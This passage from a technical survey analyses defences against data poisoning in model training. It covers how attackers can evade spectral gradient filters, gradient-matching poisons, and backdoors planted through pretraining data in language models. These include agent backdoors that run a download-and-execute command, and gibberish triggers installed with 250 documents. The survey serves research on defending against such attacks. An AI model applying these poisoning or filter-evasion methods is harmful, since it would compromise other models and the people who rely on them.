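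In the first round, the variance is largest along the decoys' line. The filter removes both decoys and almost certainly nothing else, because every other vector is tiny along that line by comparison. In the second round, the variance is largest in the direction of the eight, but its value is the same as before. The filter treats this as convergence and stops, leaving the eight to shift the mean by about 8,000 standard deviations. The proved limit at 1% is 903, and the attacker could shift the mean even more by moving the vectors farther out.

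This breaks the uncompressed algorithm, which is the version the main proof covers. RandEigen is better protected because compression randomly changes the variance along each line by a few per cent, so an attacker who can't see the random matrix has little chance of matching two variances to one part in 100,000. A check on gradient length would also remove vectors this far out. Still, a stable variance doesn't by itself mean the poison is gone, and a threshold based on the clean variance would have caught the poison here.

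The rule also cannot identify clean data. If 1,000 clean gradients have normally distributed distances, the average distance is about 0.8 standard deviations and the largest about 3.4, so the first round would remove nearly a quarter of them. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) applied RandEigen to language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, and about half of the updates the filter removed were clean.

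Huang and colleagues tried to filter out updates from participants who had trained on watermarked text, which is model-generated text with a hidden statistical pattern. RandEigen removed over 90% of these updates when the other participants used natural text. When everyone used model-generated text and the watermark caused little or no distortion, about 60% of the marked updates survived and 93% of the updates it removed were clean. The model's evaluation loss still rose by at most 0.34%, but all the clean participants had similar data, so removing some of their updates lost little unique information.

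### What the HiDRA tests can and can't support

HiDRA was a weak test of RandEigen. It plants vectors just inside the thresholds of a block-wise filter, but RandEigen uses neither thresholds nor blocks. The image network has about 262 blocks, so the planted vectors are about 16 times as far from the mean in the whole gradient as in any one block. A filter applied to the whole vector detects them immediately. Lee and colleagues themselves note that HiDRA overfits to the thresholds of the defences it was designed to beat.

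The main results also fall outside the theorem, because the table above uses a poison fraction of 20% and the theorem covers fractions only up to 8.3%. At 20%, the rule that stops the filter after it has removed 5εn gradients lets it remove all of them. Lee and colleagues also plot results for smaller fractions, where accuracy stayed high, but the attack had the same weakness there.

They describe RandEigen as the first strong aggregator to run in nearly linear time, meaning time proportional to nd apart from logarithmic factors. But theorists had produced such algorithms six years earlier. Choudhary and colleagues describe two from 2019 and explain why neither was practical for them.

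Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge gave an algorithm with a running time of order nd/ε⁶, which is linear in the size of the data, but at 1% poison the factor 1/ε⁶ is 10¹². The algorithm also requires solving a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem over matrices, and Choudhary and colleagues knew of no solver efficient enough in high dimensions. Dong, Hopkins and Li removed the dependence on ε, reducing the running time to nd times a power of log d. Choudhary and colleagues decided against using this second algorithm because its analysis requires knowing how many directions the attacker has corrupted.

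RandEigen's claim to be first is therefore wrong as a claim about theory, though it may well be the first such method run on a neural network. The 2019 results do help the defender, because they show that a dimension-independent error bound doesn't inherently require a running time that grows with d² or d³.

### Screening only part of the gradient

The filter would need less computation if it used per-example gradients from only a few layers. Liu and colleagues did this in *Spectral Lens*, using a single weight matrix from the network's last block by default, and the other matrices they tried led to the same overall conclusions. This is good enough for a diagnostic, but a defence has to deal with an attacker who knows which layers it covers. As with filtering only the last layer, the attacker could still exploit the rest of the network, where only a limit on gradient length would restrain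 them.

Choosing coordinates at random prevents the attacker from knowing which ones the filter will check, but the sample can miss attacks that change few parameters. One attack tested by Lee and colleagues changes only the vector that represents a single trigger word. In BERT, that vector has 768 entries, and a defender who samples 10,000 of the model's roughly 130 million coordinates would miss all 768 about 94% of the time.

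DnC, a defence from 2021, samples coordinates in this way and also saves time by computing the top direction only once. Choudhary and colleagues defeated it by placing one vector far out in one direction and the rest much closer in along a perpendicular direction. They chose directions that stay perpendicular on any subset of coordinates. DnC found the first direction, removed the single vector and stopped. In a test on 1,000 coordinates of CIFAR-10 gradients, the bias grew without limit as the attacker moved the vectors out. A filter that recomputed the direction would have found the rest in its next round.

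A random projection is safer than a random sample of coordinates because each compressed number mixes all the coordinates, so a change to one word's vector still shows up. The defender has to draw the projection matrix after the attacker has committed to the poison, and keep the matrix secret. Otherwise the attacker can shift the gradients in a direction that the matrix maps to zero, of which there are an enormous number, and the shift won't appear in the compressed gradients.

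Compression can also raise the largest variance of the clean gradients, from λ₁ to about λ₁(1 + √(r/k))², where k is the number of compressed dimensions and r is the effective rank. At k = 2,000 and r = 100, the variance rises by about 50%, and a defender who raises the threshold to match lets the attacker shift the mean about 22% further. At r = 20,000, the variance could rise 17-fold and the permitted shift about fourfold. Measurements suggest that real networks have lower effective ranks, so compression would weaken the filter fairly little.

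The proof for RandEigen doesn't establish this. One step uses an equation in which the top direction of the original gradients becomes, on average, the top direction of the compressed ones. The average is over random matrices. A matrix and its negative are equally likely, and negating the matrix reverses the sign of both sides, so both sides average to zero for any starting direction. A valid guarantee would need an effective-rank argument like the one above, which would require the defender to know the effective rank of the gradients being compressed.

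## Whether poisoned data can imitate clean gradients

The attackers in the previous sections could choose any gradient vectors, but a data poisoner has to find real inputs that produce them, and usually has to do so once, before training starts. If real inputs can produce only a few of the harmful vectors, such an attacker can do less damage than the theorems allow, and a much tighter guarantee might be possible.

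### Which gradients real inputs can produce

A gradient is reachable if some allowed input and label produce it at the model's current parameters. Bouaziz and colleagues trained a small image network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10. For each of the ten labels, the gradients reachable by varying an image's 3,072 values form a surface of at most 3,072 dimensions in a space of 1.6 million dimensions.

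An attacker can combine images to produce an average gradient that no single image could, and the update depends only on that average. About 520 images together have as many adjustable values as the network has parameters. At 1% poison, a batch would need 52,000 examples to include 520 poisoned ones, which is more than the CIFAR-10 training set contains.

Counting dimensions overstates how restricted the attacker is, though. To shift the average in some direction, the attacker only needs examples whose gradients extend far enough in that direction, whatever their other coordinates are. This places one requirement on each example, instead of the 1.6 million needed to match a particular vector, so the useful question is how far the gradients of real examples can extend in that direction.

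*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) answers a version of this question exactly for simple models. In linear regression with weights w, an input x with label y has the gradient (w·x − y)x. To produce any vector g, the attacker sets x = g and y = w·g − 1, so that w·x − y = 1. If inputs and labels can take any value, a data poisoner can therefore produce any gradient that a gradient attacker can.

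In logistic regression, by contrast, a badly misclassified example can have an arbitrarily large gradient, but a confidently correct one has a gradient near zero. As a result, the product w·g can be arbitrarily large but never falls below about −0.28. Because a negative product pushes the weights to grow, poisoned examples can push them to shrink with unlimited force but to grow only weakly.

This sets a minimum amount of poison for some goals. Training stops at parameters the attacker has chosen only if the poisoned gradients cancel the clean ones there. If the clean examples have an average product of 0.028 at those parameters, each poisoned example can offset at most ten clean ones, so the poison must be at least 10% of the clean data. If the clean average is negative, any amount of poison is enough.

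For neural networks, the condition still applies to the last layer, but meeting it no longer guarantees success. Lu and colleagues chose target parameters that cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 by 21.7 percentage points. Reaching those parameters exactly provably requires at least about a third as much poison as clean data. But poison equal to only 3% of the clean data, prepared once before training, cut accuracy by 13.7 points. An attacker can do most of the damage without reaching the exact target, so the minimum offers a defender little protection.

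Restricting the inputs helped more. When Lu and colleagues confined the poison's pixel values to the range found in clean MNIST images, the damage from 3% poison fell from 22.8 points to 11.3 for logistic regression, and from 9.6 to 5.9 for a small convolutional network.

### Why the two attackers are equivalent for convex losses

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in 2022 that gradient attacks and data poisoning can do equal harm in one convex setting. In their version of federated learning, each user trains a local model with a penalty on its distance from a shared global model. Each user sends the server the gradient of this penalty, which pulls the global model toward that user's local model. The proof converts a gradient attack into a dataset in two steps.

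1. Suppose the attacker's gradients settle down to a fixed vector g. The attacker could have the same effect by holding a local model whose pull equals g. With a squared-distance penalty, the pull grows in proportion to the distance, so a local model placed far enough away can supply any g.
2. The attacker then labels a large number of examples with that fake model. Training on them gives a local model as close to the fake one as the attacker wants.

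A dataset can steer the global model arbitrarily close to any target that a gradient attack of this kind can reach. Conversely, such an attack can reach any target that datasets can approach arbitrarily closely. The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and a guarantee that enough data from one user determines that user's model.

The result from Farhadkhani and colleagues sets no limit on how much data the attacker submits, which matters for a filter whose guarantee assumes a fixed share of poison. In linear regression, a single example is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label in proportion to the square of that number. They acknowledge that basic outlier detection could flag such an example. The attacker can instead use many examples with ordinary-sized inputs, but their number also grows with the square of the number of users,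 reaching about a million for 1,000 users.

The equivalence doesn't extend to deep networks. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function, so no amount of data can determine a single set of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues make an exception for training only the last layer, which is a convex problem. The attacker must then be able to construct an input that produces any chosen internal representation, which is possible in some applications with a generative model.

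### Turning malicious gradients into images

Bouaziz and colleagues tested the non-convex case directly. They adapted a technique from privacy research, in which an eavesdropper reconstructs a training image from the gradient it produced. Here the attacker starts from a malicious gradient and searches for images whose gradients come close to it. Such images may not exist, whereas the privacy problem always has a solution because a real image produced the gradient.

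Bouaziz and colleagues' data-poisoning attacker sees the model's weights before every step and makes new poison each time. It doesn't see the clean batch, but estimates the batch's gradients from a separate set of images from the same distribution. The gradient attacker has the same access, so the comparison isolates the effect of having to use real inputs.

The most effective of their three attacks was Little is Enough, which shifts every coordinate of the clean average by a small multiple of its standard deviation. The table shows its effect on the small convolutional network. Without an attack, the network reached about 67% accuracy when trained with Adam, compared with 10% for random guessing.

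| Optimiser and aggregator | Poison | Best accuracy, gradient attack | Result of data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, plain average | 1% | 10.2% | 3 of 4 runs diverged |
| Plain gradient descent, Multi-Krum | 5% | 15.0% | Accuracy fell drastically |
| Adam, plain average | 1% | 10.2% | 66.3% |
| Adam, plain average | 20% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

In the first row, every poisoned input was a valid image. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, no one had previously used data poisoning to reduce a neural network's accuracy to that of random guessing.

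Multi-Krum is a robust aggregator that averages only the gradients closest to their neighbours. With 5% of the data poisoned, it accepted about 91% of the poisoned images made with the Little is Enough attack, but almost none of those made to reverse the average gradient. An attacker can therefore make images whose gradients pass for clean ones under a distance check.

Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test a spectral filter, but the earlier formulas show whether one would remove the gradients their images were made to imitate. If each coordinate moves by one standard deviation, the vector moves by √r times the largest clean standard deviation, where r is the effective rank. With r = 100 and 5% poison, the variance along that direction is at most about 5.7 times the largest clean variance. A filter with a threshold of 9 times the largest clean variance would keep these gradients, and the mean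 would shift by half the largest clean standard deviation.

Adam rescales each update, so one bad step can't move the parameters far. In the Adam rows, an attacker who could send any vector still stopped the network from learning at all, but one who had to send images only slowed it down. At 20% poison, the network took 22 epochs (passes through the data) to reach its best accuracy, compared with 4 without an attack. This could mean that no image produces the required gradient, or only that the search failed to find one. The experiment can't distinguish the two, and a defender can't rely on an attacker's search failing.

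Vision transformers were also vulnerable when trained with Adam, although the attacks needed more poisoned data and succeeded less often. Reversing the average gradient worked at high poison fractions, while the Little is Enough attack only slowed training.

Against plain gradient descent with a plain average, Little is Enough did the most harm when pixels could take any value, less when the poison had to be a valid image, and least when each poisoned image had to be nearly identical to a real one.

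Bouaziz and colleagues call this a worst-case scenario. It could roughly describe an insider, or a participant in federated learning who can see the shared model and choose new data each round. Someone who plants web pages months before a language model trains on them can't see the model's weights or adjust the pages in response.

### Poison prepared once

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) introduced gradient matching, which works under these tighter conditions. The attacker wants the trained model to put one chosen image, the target, into a chosen wrong class. Adding the target to the training set with the wrong label would do this, but a person checking the data could notice. The attacker instead takes images that belong to the wrong class and slightly alters their pixels until their combined gradient points the same way as the gradient of the mislabelled target. The labels stay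 correct, and training on these images pushes the model towards the mistake.

The attacker matches the gradients at a single set of parameters, those of a clean model trained beforehand. The attack matches only their direction because gradient lengths change greatly over training. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the training gradient stays aligned with the target's gradient and the learning rate is small enough, every training step makes the intended mistake more likely. They call continued alignment their strongest assumption, since the attacker arranges it at only one point. In their measurements, the average alignment stayed positive throughout a poisoned training run and was negative in a clean one.

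The attacker needs to know the network's architecture, but not its starting weights or the order of the data. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded in 90% of attempts against a ResNet-18. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images gave an 80% success rate. The attack succeeded less often when the attacker guessed the architecture wrongly. In a benchmark that allowed smaller pixel changes, poison made for a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on that network and 8% on a VGG11. Preparing the poison on several architectures at once raised the success rate on the VGG11 to 35%.

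### Do matched poisons lie inside the clean spread?

Geiping and colleagues found that the poisoned images were distributed like clean ones in the network's internal features, so defences that detect outliers in those features did little better than guessing. The evidence on gradients is less favourable to the attacker. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) reports that the gradients of effective poisons become isolated after a few epochs, before the model makes the intended mistake. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) offers a reason. Only some images can match the target gradient under small pixel changes, and those that do lie on sharp peaks of the training loss, where a slight further change alters the gradient considerably.

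Isolation makes these examples easier to find by comparing neighbours, but they can still pass a spectral filter, which tests for high variance along a shared direction. The isolated poisons differ from one another as well as from the clean data, and share only a component along the target's gradient. By the earlier calculation, even if 1% of the examples had gradients of ordinary length pointing in exactly the same direction, they would add only about one clean variance at r = 100. Their gradients would have to be nearly three times as long to reach a threshold of 9.

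Filtering by loss doesn't help either. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* found that discarding the examples with the highest loss removed more clean images than poisons. A later section covers how gradient filters and other defences perform against this attack.

Average success rates also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to try to get 100 CIFAR-10 aeroplane images misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%. The attack always worked in 59% of cases, but in 17% it succeeded less than 40% of the time.

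Xu and colleagues could predict much of this without running an attack, by measuring how often a clean model classified the target correctly during training. For aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the images the model had classified correctly most often and 94% of the time on those it had classified correctly least often. The gap was wider on a VGG-13 network, where the attack succeeded on between 9% and 22% of the first group, depending on which wrong class it aimed for, and on 100% of the second. The measure didn't work reliably on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images for each. Xu and colleagues attribute the unreliability to poorly fitted models.

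They argue that researchers should judge these attacks on the hardest targets. That is sensible when the attacker needs one particular image misclassified. A defender who has to protect every input should look at the easiest targets, where Xu and colleagues found gradient matching more dangerous than its average results suggest.

### How much tighter a guarantee could be

Limiting an attacker to poisoned data, rather than arbitrary gradients, does not in general improve a filter's guarantee. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved that a data poisoner can force an error in the loss of order εσ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of the clean gradients and μ measures the curvature of the loss. Existing methods keep the error to the same order even when attackers send arbitrary gradients. This holds for losses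 where a small gradient means a loss close to the minimum.

The proof turns the earlier example of 0s and planted 10s into training data for a model with one parameter and a squared-error loss. In this model the attacker can produce any gradient, because the gradient is proportional to the parameter minus the data point, and the attacker can choose any data point. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a better bound for a problem where the inputs are limited.

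If no allowed example has a gradient more than M clean standard deviations from the clean average in any direction, then poisoning a fraction ε of the data can't shift the average by more than εM, even without a filter. At 1% poison, a variance threshold of 9 lets the attacker place gradients 28 standard deviations from the clean average, so the limit helps only if M is below 28. With M = 10, the largest shift falls from 0.28 to 0.10 standard deviations. At 0.1% poison, it falls from 0.09 to 0.01, a larger relative drop, because the shift allowed by the limit shrinks in proportion to ε, while the shift allowed by the filter alone shrinks in proportion to √ε.

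M is hard to establish. Pixel values are bounded, so M is finite for an image network at any given parameters, but the defender would have to bound it over every possible image and at every step of training. M also can't be smaller than the reach of the most extreme clean example, since the attacker can submit copies of that example. The heavy-tailed gradients measured in language models suggest this reach is long.

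Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that a cap on gradient length separates the two attackers in one respect. They studied generalisation error, the gap between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. They measured it through stability, which is how much the trained model's loss on any example can change when one honest training example is replaced. Their aggregator, SMEA, discards as many gradients as there are corrupted participants, keeps the subset whose largest variance in any direction is smallest, and averages it. SMEA is an idealised relative of the spectral filter.

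When f of n participants are corrupt and the loss is convex, poisoning worsens stability by an amount proportional to f/(n − f). Gradient attacks worsen it by an amount at least proportional to √(f/(n − 2f)) when at least a third of the participants are corrupt. The two rates are 0.5 and 1 with 5 corrupt participants out of 15, and 0.875 and about 2.6 with 7 out of 15.

The difference comes from what each attacker can do after training starts. A data poisoner chooses its examples before training, and each one still produces a gradient of the same loss, whose length is capped. A gradient attacker can watch the other participants and send a very different vector as soon as one honest example changes. The bound for poisoning holds for any rule that averages n − f of the gradients, so it depends on the cap on gradient length rather than on how the filter chooses gradients.

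This is consistent with the 2024 result by Farhadkhani and colleagues, which concerns how well training minimises the loss on the honest data. Both kinds of attacker can distort the average gradient equally badly at a single step, but the final model's sensitivity to individual examples differs between them.

The proved gap between gradient attacks and data poisoning starts when a third of participants are corrupt, far above the 1 to 5% that is practical for someone poisoning web data. Below a third, the best known upper bound for gradient attacks is proportional to √(f/(n − f)), where f of the n participants are corrupt. When 1% are corrupt, that factor is about 0.1, compared with 0.01 for poisoning, but no one has proved that a gradient attacker can reach the bound. Boudou and colleagues simulated 15 participants with one to seven of them corrupt, and their gradient attack did more harm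 than the worst-case poisoning in every case.

Even the better rate gives a weak guarantee over a long training run, because the bound also grows with the number of steps and the square of the maximum gradient norm. With a learning rate of 0.1, 10,000 steps, gradient norms of at most 1 and 1% poison, Boudou and colleagues' bound on the added loss is about 20, whereas a classifier that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3.

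## Whether a small gradient error means small harm

Even if the filter works as its proof requires and always keeps the average gradient within a distance b of the clean one, the defender still has to show what that limit implies for the trained model. Training repeats the error thousands of times.

### How a small bias adds up

Each training step moves the parameters by the learning rate η times the average gradient, so a gradient bias of size b can shift the step by as much as ηb. If the attacker always pushes in the same direction, these shifts can total ηTb after T steps. With η = 0.1 and b = 0.01, 10,000 steps can shift the parameters by 10, a thousand times the size of the bias.

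A strongly convex loss limits how far a gradient error can push the parameters. For example, the loss ½ξw² has curvature ξ and its minimum at w = 0. Its gradient ξw grows with distance from the minimum, so a constant error of b = 0.01 stops pushing the parameter outwards once ξw equals b. With ξ = 1, the parameter drifts at most 0.01 units, with an excess loss of 0.00005. With ξ = 0.01, it can drift 1 unit, with an excess loss of 0.005. With no curvature, nothing opposes the error, and the parameter drifts the full 10 units.

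A falling learning rate also limits the drift. If the rate at step t is c/t, the rates over 10,000 steps add up to only 9.8c. Boudou and colleagues assume a schedule that falls at least this fast in their stability bounds for non-convex losses. The factor in these bounds is again smaller for data poisoning than for gradient attacks. But trainers of large networks usually keep the rate high for much of the run.

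A loss with several valleys may not pull the parameters back to where they would have gone without the attack. For example, the loss (w² − 1)²/4 has valleys at −1 and 1 and a ridge at 0. The slope between the ridge and either valley is at most 0.385 in magnitude, so a larger bias can push a settled model over the ridge, and the model stays in the other valley after the attack ends. Early in training, a much smaller bias is enough. At w = 0.01 the slope is only about 0.01 in magnitude, so a bias of 0.02 toward the other valley would send the model there.

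Deep networks also have directions in which the loss is almost flat. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, estimated the curvature of a language model with 168 million parameters and found a long tail of nearly flat directions. In their theory, poison has most of its effect along these directions, because a small contamination produces a large displacement there, and longer training lets it affect more of them. They present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

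### What a critical point promises

For a non-convex loss, *Sever*'s theorem guarantees only an approximate critical point, and a model at such a point can be useless. For example, if every weight in a simple ten-class network is zero, each layer's gradient is zero too, because it is multiplied by the output or the weights of another layer. With balanced classes, this is an exact critical point, yet the network gives every class the same probability and has a loss of 2.3.

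Ordinary training rarely stops at such points, because most are saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, and a small random nudge is enough to escape. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that an attacker can make a saddle harder to leave. For example, the loss (x² − y²)/2 has a saddle at the origin and gradient (x, −y), so gradient descent moves away from the saddle along y. An attacker who adds (0, 2y) turns the gradient into (x, y), the gradient of a bowl-shaped loss with its minimum at the saddle. If the attacker can bias the gradient by at most Δ, this works wherever |y| ≤ Δ/2, so nudges smaller than Δ/2 fail.

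To escape saddle points, Yin and colleagues' method gives the parameters larger nudges, several times, and judges whether they have escaped by how far they then move. If the gradients it receives have an error of Δ, it reaches a point where the gradient is of order Δ and the loss curves downwards by at most about Δ^(2/5). No algorithm that receives gradients with this error can guarantee a gradient below Δ/2 or rule out downward curvature of √Δ/2. If Δ is 0.01, the method leaves downward curvature of up to 0.16, ignoring constants, and no method can guarantee less than 0.05.

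*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) also aims for approximate local minima. But a local minimum can still have a high loss.

The defender can fill much of this gap by measuring the model's accuracy on clean test data, because a model stuck at a bad critical point does badly there. This check fails when the harm is confined to inputs that the test data doesn't contain.

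### Two models with the same clean loss

Consider a model that estimates the brightness of an image from two inputs. The first, x₁, is the brightness itself. The second, x₂, is the value of a corner pixel that is 0 (black) in every clean image. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the clean labels equal x₁ plus random noise.

| | Model A, weights (1, 0) | Model B, weights (1, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for brightness 1, corner pixel black | 1 | 1 |
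| Gradient of the clean loss | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Prediction for brightness 1, corner pixel lit (x₂ = 1) | 1 | −4 |

The two models agree on every clean image, so they have the same clean loss. The gradient for w₂ is the average of the error times x₂, which is zero for any w₂. Both models therefore minimize the clean loss exactly, and model B satisfies *Sever*'s conclusion with zero error. The loss is convex, but convexity doesn't rule out model B. Only strong convexity would, and this loss isn't strongly convex because it is flat along w₂.

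The same argument applies to a deep network. If a backdoored network reaches the minimum clean loss, the gradient of that loss is zero at its parameters.

An attacker can turn model A into model B by adding images with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and the label −4. At model A, each has an error of 5 and a gradient of (5, 5). With one such image in each batch of 1,000, the gradient bias along w₂ is only 0.005. The clean images hold w₁ near 1 but never affect w₂. At a learning rate of 0.1, w₂ covers 63% of the distance to −5 in 10,000 steps and 95% in 30,000.

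If the label noise gives the clean gradients a standard deviation of 1, the planted gradients are about 7 units long. At 0.1% poison, a variance test with a threshold of 9 admits gradients up to 89 units from the mean. A length check would catch the planted gradients in a model this small, but not in a network with an effective rank of 100, where typical clean gradients are longer than that.

Filtering after training, as *Sever* does, is no better. By then the model fits the poisoned images exactly, so their gradients are zero, like those of the spam emails that *Sever* missed in its first two rounds. The filter therefore does not single them out for removal, and the theorem's conclusion about the clean gradient is still true.

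In practice, a trigger may occasionally appear in clean data. If one clean image in a million had a lit corner pixel and a correct label, model B's clean loss would be higher by 0.0000125. These images would also pull w₂ back towards zero. If there were as many of them as poisoned images, w₂ would settle halfway, at −2.5. An attacker therefore prefers a trigger that almost never appears in clean data.

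### Spare capacity

The backdoor is possible because the model has a weight that the clean task doesn't use. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, generalized this idea for two-class problems. They define memorization capacity as the largest number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that the model class can label arbitrarily while still classifying essentially all clean data correctly. No attack meets their definition of a successful backdoor when this capacity is zero. When it is positive, the learner can end up with a model that applies the true classifier to clean inputs and the attacker's to the rest.

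For linear classifiers, the trigger can be any direction that the clean data doesn't use. The attacker may not need to know the data, because a random direction is good enough once there are many more dimensions than the data occupies. The number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the model class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. This number doesn't depend on how many clean examples there are, so the poisoned share can be arbitrarily small if the dataset is large enough.

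Limiting a model's capacity can expose poisoned data. Manoj and Blum show that if the trigger is smaller than the margin separating the two classes, a linear classifier with bounded weights cannot fit both the clean data and enough poisoned data. The training loss then stays above zero, which alerts the defender. Large networks usually have spare capacity, so their trainers don't get this warning.

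In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a realistic example of poisoned models that matched unpoisoned ones on clean inputs. They trained language models on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which they had poisoned 0.1%, and then turned the models into agents that issue commands on a user's computer. Many of the poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that file paths containing a certain company's name require a command that downloads and runs a script. After clean fine-tuning, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests that mentioned such a path.

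After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The poisoned models also never issued the malicious command when tested on ordinary command-line requests. A defender who compared the models on clean inputs would not have detected the poisoning.

Some backdoors also leave little trace in other spectral tests. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) studied tests that look for unusual curvature in the loss as the input changes, rather than unusual variance in the gradients. In a mathematical model of very wide networks, as the triggered input gets closer to the poisoned training examples, the trace shrinks with the square of the distance between them, while the backdoor's effect hardly changes. In image networks, as the poison fraction rose, the attack became effective before the trace became visible.

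It may still be possible to find a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose triggering rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and recover the rule, so a rule too hard to recover this way would also be too hard to install. Results from experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. But the defender needs triggered examples, and a limit on the average gradient doesn't provide them.

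### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

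The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned fraction ε was 0.00016%, and √ε is about 0.0013. Under a variance threshold of 9, this much poison can shift the average gradient over the whole dataset by at most 0.0036 clean standard deviations. At 1% poison, the limit is 0.28.

The effect on the models was large. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose by more than 200 when the trigger was present, and an increase of 50 means the text is clearly degraded. Without the trigger, the models produced normal text.

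Souly and colleagues didn't run a filter, but the poison very probably stayed within the bound. To exceed it over the whole dataset, the poisoned gradients would have to lie about 2,200 clean standard deviations from the clean mean, or about 200 times the length of a typical clean gradient at an effective rank of 100. The poison's share of the data was also about 1/800 of the 0.125% that the usefulness condition allowed for a language model with an effective rank of 10, a noise scale of 1,000 sequences and the same threshold. So training could have been making guaranteed progress on the clean loss while the model learned the backdoor.

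If a filter runs at every step, very few of the batches it checks would contain poison. If the trainer packs the text into sequences of 1,000 tokens and batches of 1,000 sequences, the run takes 260,000 steps, and fewer than 500 of them contain any poison. In those steps, the poison would appear as one or two odd documents in a thousand, and ordinary web text also contains odd documents.

### How the required poison scales

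The brightness model suggests why the number of poisoned images can matter more than their share. Clean images never move w₂, so at a given learning rate and batch size, its value depends only on how many poisoned images the model has seen. In real networks, clean data does weaken the backdoor somewhat. Souly and colleagues installed a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate slowly fell.

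They also found that the attack was less efficient when each batch contained many poisoned examples. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison, which would mean that the attack's effect accumulates over those updates.

An attacker also needs fewer poisoned images when the trigger is stronger. Suppose the lit corner pixel has the value α instead of 1. Each poisoned image then moves w₂ by α times as much, and each unit of w₂ changes the triggered prediction by α times as much, so the effect per image is α² times as large. If the pixel is ten times as bright, the attacker needs a hundredth as many images, and the required brightness is proportional to one over the square root of the number of poisoned images.

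Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derive this law for models whose internal features stay fixed during training. For a model that learns its features, the required trigger strength α grows only as ε^(−1/4). They represent feature learning by aligning one neuron, which squares its input, with the trigger. The neuron's response to a triggered input grows with α², and training gives it a weight proportional to εα², so the total effect is proportional to εα⁴. A hundredfold cut in poison then requires a trigger 3.2 times as strong, compared with 10 times for fixed features. In both cases, clean accuracy changes only by order ε². When the task was to distinguish two handwritten digits, with 1% poison and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without.

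The theory doesn't fully explain the 250-document result. If the dataset grows 20-fold and the number of poisoned documents stays fixed, the theory still requires a trigger about 2.1 times stronger, whereas Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. The analysis also assumes unlimited data and a single neuron, so it is better evidence that the poisoned share of the data matters little than that it doesn't matter at all.

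Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model with different numbers of clean and poisoned examples. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those made up almost half of the data, and installation became common from about 1,000.

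The number of poisoned documents needed may not stay constant for more complex behaviour. Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes an agent issue a malicious command when a request contains a rare string of characters. In single training runs, the agent issued the command on 20% of triggered requests at 0.1% poison, but on 1.4% when the poison was reduced to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not extend to larger models or to behaviours more harmful than producing gibberish.

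### What error on a chosen input is unavoidable

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies how well any learning method can protect a single input chosen by the attacker. The attacker sees the training set and the test input, then changes a share ε of the training examples to cause a mistake on that input. Researchers showed in 2022 that if some rule in the model class labels all the data correctly, the best achievable error is of order Dε, where D is the VC dimension of the class. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that without this assumption, the best achievable excess error is of order √(Dε), up to logarithmic factors.

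The square root comes from a problem about predicting a coin toss. The learner sees 10,000 earlier tosses of a fair coin, and the attacker, who knows the next result, may change some of them. The attacker can almost always fool a learner who predicts the majority result. The number of heads is nearly always within 150 of 5,000, so changing about 150 tosses, or 1.5%, lets the attacker choose the majority.

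The learner does better if it predicts heads with a probability that rises gradually as the share of heads passes one half. If the rise spans a range of width s, an attacker who shifts the share by ε changes the probability by only about ε/s. But a wider range also makes the learner guess wrong more often on coins that really are biased, which adds an error of about s. These two effects balance at s = √ε, so 1% poison leaves an excess error of about 0.1, ignoring constants.

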